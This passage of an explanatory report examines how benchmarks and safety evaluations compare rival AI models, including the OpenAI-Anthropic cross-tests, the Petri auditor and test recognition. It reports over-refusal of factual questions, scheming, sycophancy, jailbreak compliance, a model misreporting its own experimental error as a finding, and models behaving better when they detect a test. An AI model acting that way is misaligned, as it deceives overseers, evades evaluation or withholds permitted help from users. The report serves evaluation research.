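The choice of items would matter much less if one underlying ability determined performance on all of them. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not simply to the number of abilities. Krakauer applies this idea to AI by treating 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the battery of tests. Earlier attempts to count models' abilities produced different results. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found only one.

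Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied principal component analysis to models' benchmark scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first sum, called the first component, captured about half the variation. It gave similar positive weights to very different benchmarks, such as 0.30 for difficult science questions and 0.23 for fixing software, so a model that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

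The second component was only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with the components of random data. It gave positive weights to tests of agents that do office work or operate a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, while the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's. The remaining components looked like noise. Most models were missing some scores, so Epoch AI estimated them from the nearest neighbours in the data, which could have strengthened any patterns in the known scores.

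A large general factor is weaker evidence that rival models are alike than it seems. Epoch AI has since cautioned that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose that progress between generations contributes a variance of 9 to the scores on each of two benchmarks, and that differences among models of the same generation contribute a variance of 1 to each and are unrelated. The correlation between the benchmarks is then

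9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9,

even though knowing which of two current models is better on one benchmark reveals nothing about the other. To find out whether private data is pulling rivals apart, researchers would have to run the analysis on models released within a few months of each other, and repeat it for each new generation.

The general factor also has more than one explanation. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on every task, so improving it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thought the large sums developers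 spend on specialised data might be stronger evidence. If the contingent account is right, two companies' models can score equally because the companies bought equally good training for each skill, and the scores could diverge once the companies' priorities differ.

A similar pattern appeared in 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, giving models more credit for doing well on harder ones. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable scored 167. The order of these scores means more than the size of the gaps. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that modelling assumptions determine the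 distances between points on the index, much as they do for IQ, so a three-point gap in one part of the scale needn't represent a larger difference in capability than a two-point gap in another.

OpenAI's next release had the same relative weakness on a separate test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. Either overall ranking would mislead a buyer who wanted a model for programming.

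### Near ties and real work

Epoch AI has also checked whether its index predicts performance on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two in the title, which were nearly tied at the top of the index. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Because every model failed, this result alone doesn't show whether the two leaders fell short in the same way.

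An October round with the previous versions gives more detail. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work, so here too a near tie on the index went with a tie on the work. The published examples of their mistakes are quite different:

- GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a finding about the models' abilities.
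- Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

These examples come from different tasks, so they don't establish that either model would have avoided the other's mistake. Comparing both models on every criterion would show whether they do. Hong and colleagues had also dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Astra couldn't do that task, dropping it hid a difference in Fable's favour. More generally, if evaluators drop each task once any model masters it, only tasks that all models find hard will remain, and the models will look more alike than they are.

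Tests with a strict standard can still separate models. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the share of freelance projects that each model completed at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by people. The share was 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the gap between the two Anthropic models was larger than the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. However, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this benchmark and two others in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and concluded that their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a model could do a whole job.

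### Practice tasks that resemble the test

Hong and colleagues compare some AI training to teaching a high school student just to do well on the SAT. Companies can easily train models this way, even by accident and without copying any benchmark questions, because RL environments have the same parts as benchmarks for agents. Suppose a benchmark asks models to book business trips on a replica of a travel site, and a company trains its model on a similar replica whose grader checks only the final booking record. The model may learn where the site's menus are and that the grader doesn't check whether it read the cancellation terms. Its benchmark score would rise, but it might be little better at booking trips on other sites.

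The obvious check is a new test. In an invented case, company A's model scores 80% on the public benchmark and 60% on a new one, while company B's scores 75% and 70%. The new test may simply be harder, so the useful figure is how much further A's model fell than B's:

(80 − 60) − (75 − 70) = 15 points.

The subtraction removes any difference in difficulty that affects both models equally. The remaining 15 points could mean that A's private environments resembled the public benchmark, or just as well that B's resembled the new one. If both companies had bought the same environment from a vendor, both scores might fall by 15 points as a result, and the subtraction would give zero.

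Outsiders would need to know both companies' training data to choose between these explanations. Epoch AI faced the same problem in trying to tell the deep world from the contingent one. The obvious experiment is to give models an unusual test and see whether their scores follow the general factor, but nobody outside the companies knows what is unusual for a given model. Epoch AI also suspected that tests get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make the new tests people hear about an unrepresentative sample.

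Keeping test questions secret prevents companies from training on those questions, but not on similar environments. The makers of a private test may also share suppliers with these companies. Kan and colleagues, for example, built their tasks with 14 specialised data firms. If any of those firms also sell training tasks, the test could resemble their customers' training data more closely than other companies' data. A tester could ask suppliers to disclose such sales, which would reveal less than publishing the training data.

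### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A company's own safety tests tend to cover the failures it already worries about. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal tests on the other's public models. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

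The models differed most in how often they declined to answer. On factual questions without web access, Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far less. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more information. On a second set of short factual questions, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. Which company's model did better therefore depends on the scoring rule, as a hypothetical case with 100 questions shows.

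| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Share of attempted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 12 | 18 | 70 | 40% |
| Bold model | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |

The bold model scores higher if the rule counts right answers, the cautious one scores higher if it counts errors, and they tie if it counts only attempted answers. No scoring rule is neutral between the two. OpenAI said that the Claude models' refusals limited their usefulness and recommended giving the problem specific attention. It also suggested that models trained with a browser may perform poorly without one. If so, the test measured them outside their normal working conditions.

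In another test, each model was told to act as a mathematics tutor who never gives away the answer, then pressed to give it away. The two best performers, Sonnet 4 and o3, resisted most attempts but gave in to different ones. Sonnet resisted appeals to authority and sympathy, such as a message from a "program director" or a plea to help a blind learner, but was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had just changed. o3 showed the opposite pattern. As in the bookkeeping example, adding more appeals to sympathy would favour Sonnet, while adding more false rule changes would favour o3.

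Even the same result can have different causes. When testers translated harmful requests into languages with little online text, such as Guaraní, the Claude models sometimes complied with none of them, apparently because they hadn't understood the requests. A scorer would record this as resistance, but a later Claude model that understood Guaraní better might comply. The automatic grader also made mistakes on every model, but more often on the Claude models, because it tended to misread a tactful redirection as compliance. OpenAI checked many transcripts by hand and concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

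The origin of the tests also mattered. OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, a set of conversations in which people had searched for ways to make OpenAI's models break their instructions. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI expected, since nobody had searched for Claude's weaknesses. The results from the 13 scenarios about scheming, meaning deceptive or sabotaging behaviour, were more surprising. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research had developed nearly all of them against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, yet when OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model, the two companies' models schemed at nearly the same average rate. Each model still did especially well or badly in particular scenarios. Some ways of failing evidently carried over between companies, and averaging over the 13 scenarios hid those that didn't.

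eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were the most likely in Anthropic's tests to comply with malicious requests, such as those about terrorist attacks or bioweapons. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* adds that every model tested except o3 showed some sycophancy. OpenAI said these results largely matched problems it was already working on. It found Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour and what Anthropic called "Spirituality & Gratitude" more novel, and these covered areas it had not prioritised internally.

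Anthropic continued testing across companies in 2026, running simulations on models from six companies, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and several Claude models. It looked for two broad kinds of failure, carrying out a harmful request and acting on the model's own motives against the user's instructions, for instance to protect another model. The simulations give all the models a common test, but because one company chose the scenarios, they lack a second company's ideas about what might go wrong, which made the 2025 exercise useful.

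### Petri, an automated auditor

Such exercises need two companies to cooperate, but open tools let anyone attempt something similar. Anthropic released one called Petri in October 2025 and first applied it to 14 leading models. A tester writes a short seed instruction describing a situation to explore. An AI agent turns it into a simulated scenario and talks with the target model over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript. From 111 seed instructions, Petri drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviours.

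Lower scores are better, and most scores in Anthropic's first published results were close to zero. For deceiving the user, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, about 0.07, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest of the Claude models, about 0.01. On sycophancy, Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score of all, about 0.007, while the older Claude Opus 3 had one of the highest, nearly 0.04, level with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a model's release date may have mattered more than its maker on this measure.

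Sonnet 4.5 also had the best overall score, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. An Anthropic model would probably do well on even a fair Anthropic test, because a company trains its models to avoid the behaviours it chooses to measure. Judge models' bias towards similar models could add to this advantage. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Meridian's independence should help with the choice of future scenarios, but companies can still build training environments from the existing ones, which are public.

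Petri starts every model from the same seeds, but the conversations differ because the auditing agent responds to what the target does. If one model refuses at once and another hesitates, the agent may press the second much further. This makes Petri better at finding each model's own weaknesses, but two scores from the same seed can come from situations of unequal difficulty.

### Recognition of a test

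A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and models differ in how often they realise it. Let *q* be the probability that a model recognises a test, and let *r*₁ and *r*₀ be its rates of misbehaviour when it does and doesn't. The evaluation observes

*q* *r*₁ + (1 − *q*) *r*₀.

In an invented example, both models misbehave 1% of the time when they recognise the test.

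| | Recognises the test | Misbehaves if it doesn't | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Model B | 20% | 6% | 5.0% |

The test finds almost no difference between A and B, although A would misbehave more than three times as often as B in real use that neither mistook for a test. The error can also go the other way, because some models may be more reckless when they believe nothing is real. In Anthropic's 2026 security incidents, the models had been told they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that they weren't.

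Testers can't solve this by keeping only the runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Filtering could also leave only the more realistic scenarios for A but nearly all the scenarios for B, so the two models would no longer be compared on the same ones.

The alternative is to make tests harder to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios, along with measures to make its scenarios more realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a tool on top of Petri that simulates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models considered that they might be in a test much less often in this setting than in Petri itself. AISI also checked whether models could tell its simulations from records of its staff's real work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

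Checks like this are easier for a company to run well on its own models, because it has records of how people use them. Anthropic has far more real Claude conversations to imitate than any outsider, and OpenAI has the same advantage with ChatGPT. As companies keep more of their users' activity to themselves, each will be able to build realistic tests for its own models but only rough ones for its rivals'. An independent tester might then find that every model shows some suspicion of being tested, but some more than others.

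### Common tests and fitted tests

One response to these differences is to keep testing every model with the same scenarios, tools and scoring rule. Regulators can then set one threshold and buyers can rank products, but the tests miss any failure their designers didn't think to include. Common tests can also remove a model's normal protections. OpenAI's models accept a separate developer message with instructions that outrank the user's. When OpenAI used this message in the tutoring test, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. OpenAI left those figures out of the main comparison because Claude had no similar mechanism.

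The other response is to fit tests to each model. The *ADELE technical blog* compares this to psychologists using different tests for children and adults. Testers can then look for weaknesses that only one company's private training has produced, but the results depend on how hard they search. Suppose model A misbehaves on 1 prompt in 100 and model B on 1 in 200. A tester who tries 100 prompts on A has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure, while one who tries 300 on B has a 78% chance, so testing is more likely to find a failure in the safer model. Testers can agree on a number of attempts, but they can't easily equalise skill, and a company's staff know their own models best.

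A fixed scenario may convince one model and look staged to another. A tester can instead fit the scenario to each model, adjusting it until the model stops saying it suspects a test. But the model may still suspect one without saying so, and the scenarios may end up more realistic for some models than for others.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by fitting a set of prompts to each model and then running every set on every model. The failure rates below are invented.

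| | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts found by attacking A | 40% | 10% |
| Prompts found by attacking B | 12% | 35% |

With only the first set, A would look four times as bad as B. OpenAI was in this position when it replayed to Claude the conversations in which its own models had failed. Comparing the 12% with the 10% is fairer, because each model then faces prompts that testers developed against the other. The table also provides a measure of likeness. The average failure rate is 37.5% on prompts aimed at a model and 11% on prompts aimed at its rival, a ratio of about 0.29. If testers repeated the exercise with the same effort on each new generation and the ratio fell, the companies' models would probably be developing more separate weaknesses. However, the ratio could also fall because models recognize tests designed for their rivals. If testers had tuned a scenario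 until it seemed real to A, B might still recognize it as a test and pass for that reason, even if it shared A's weakness.
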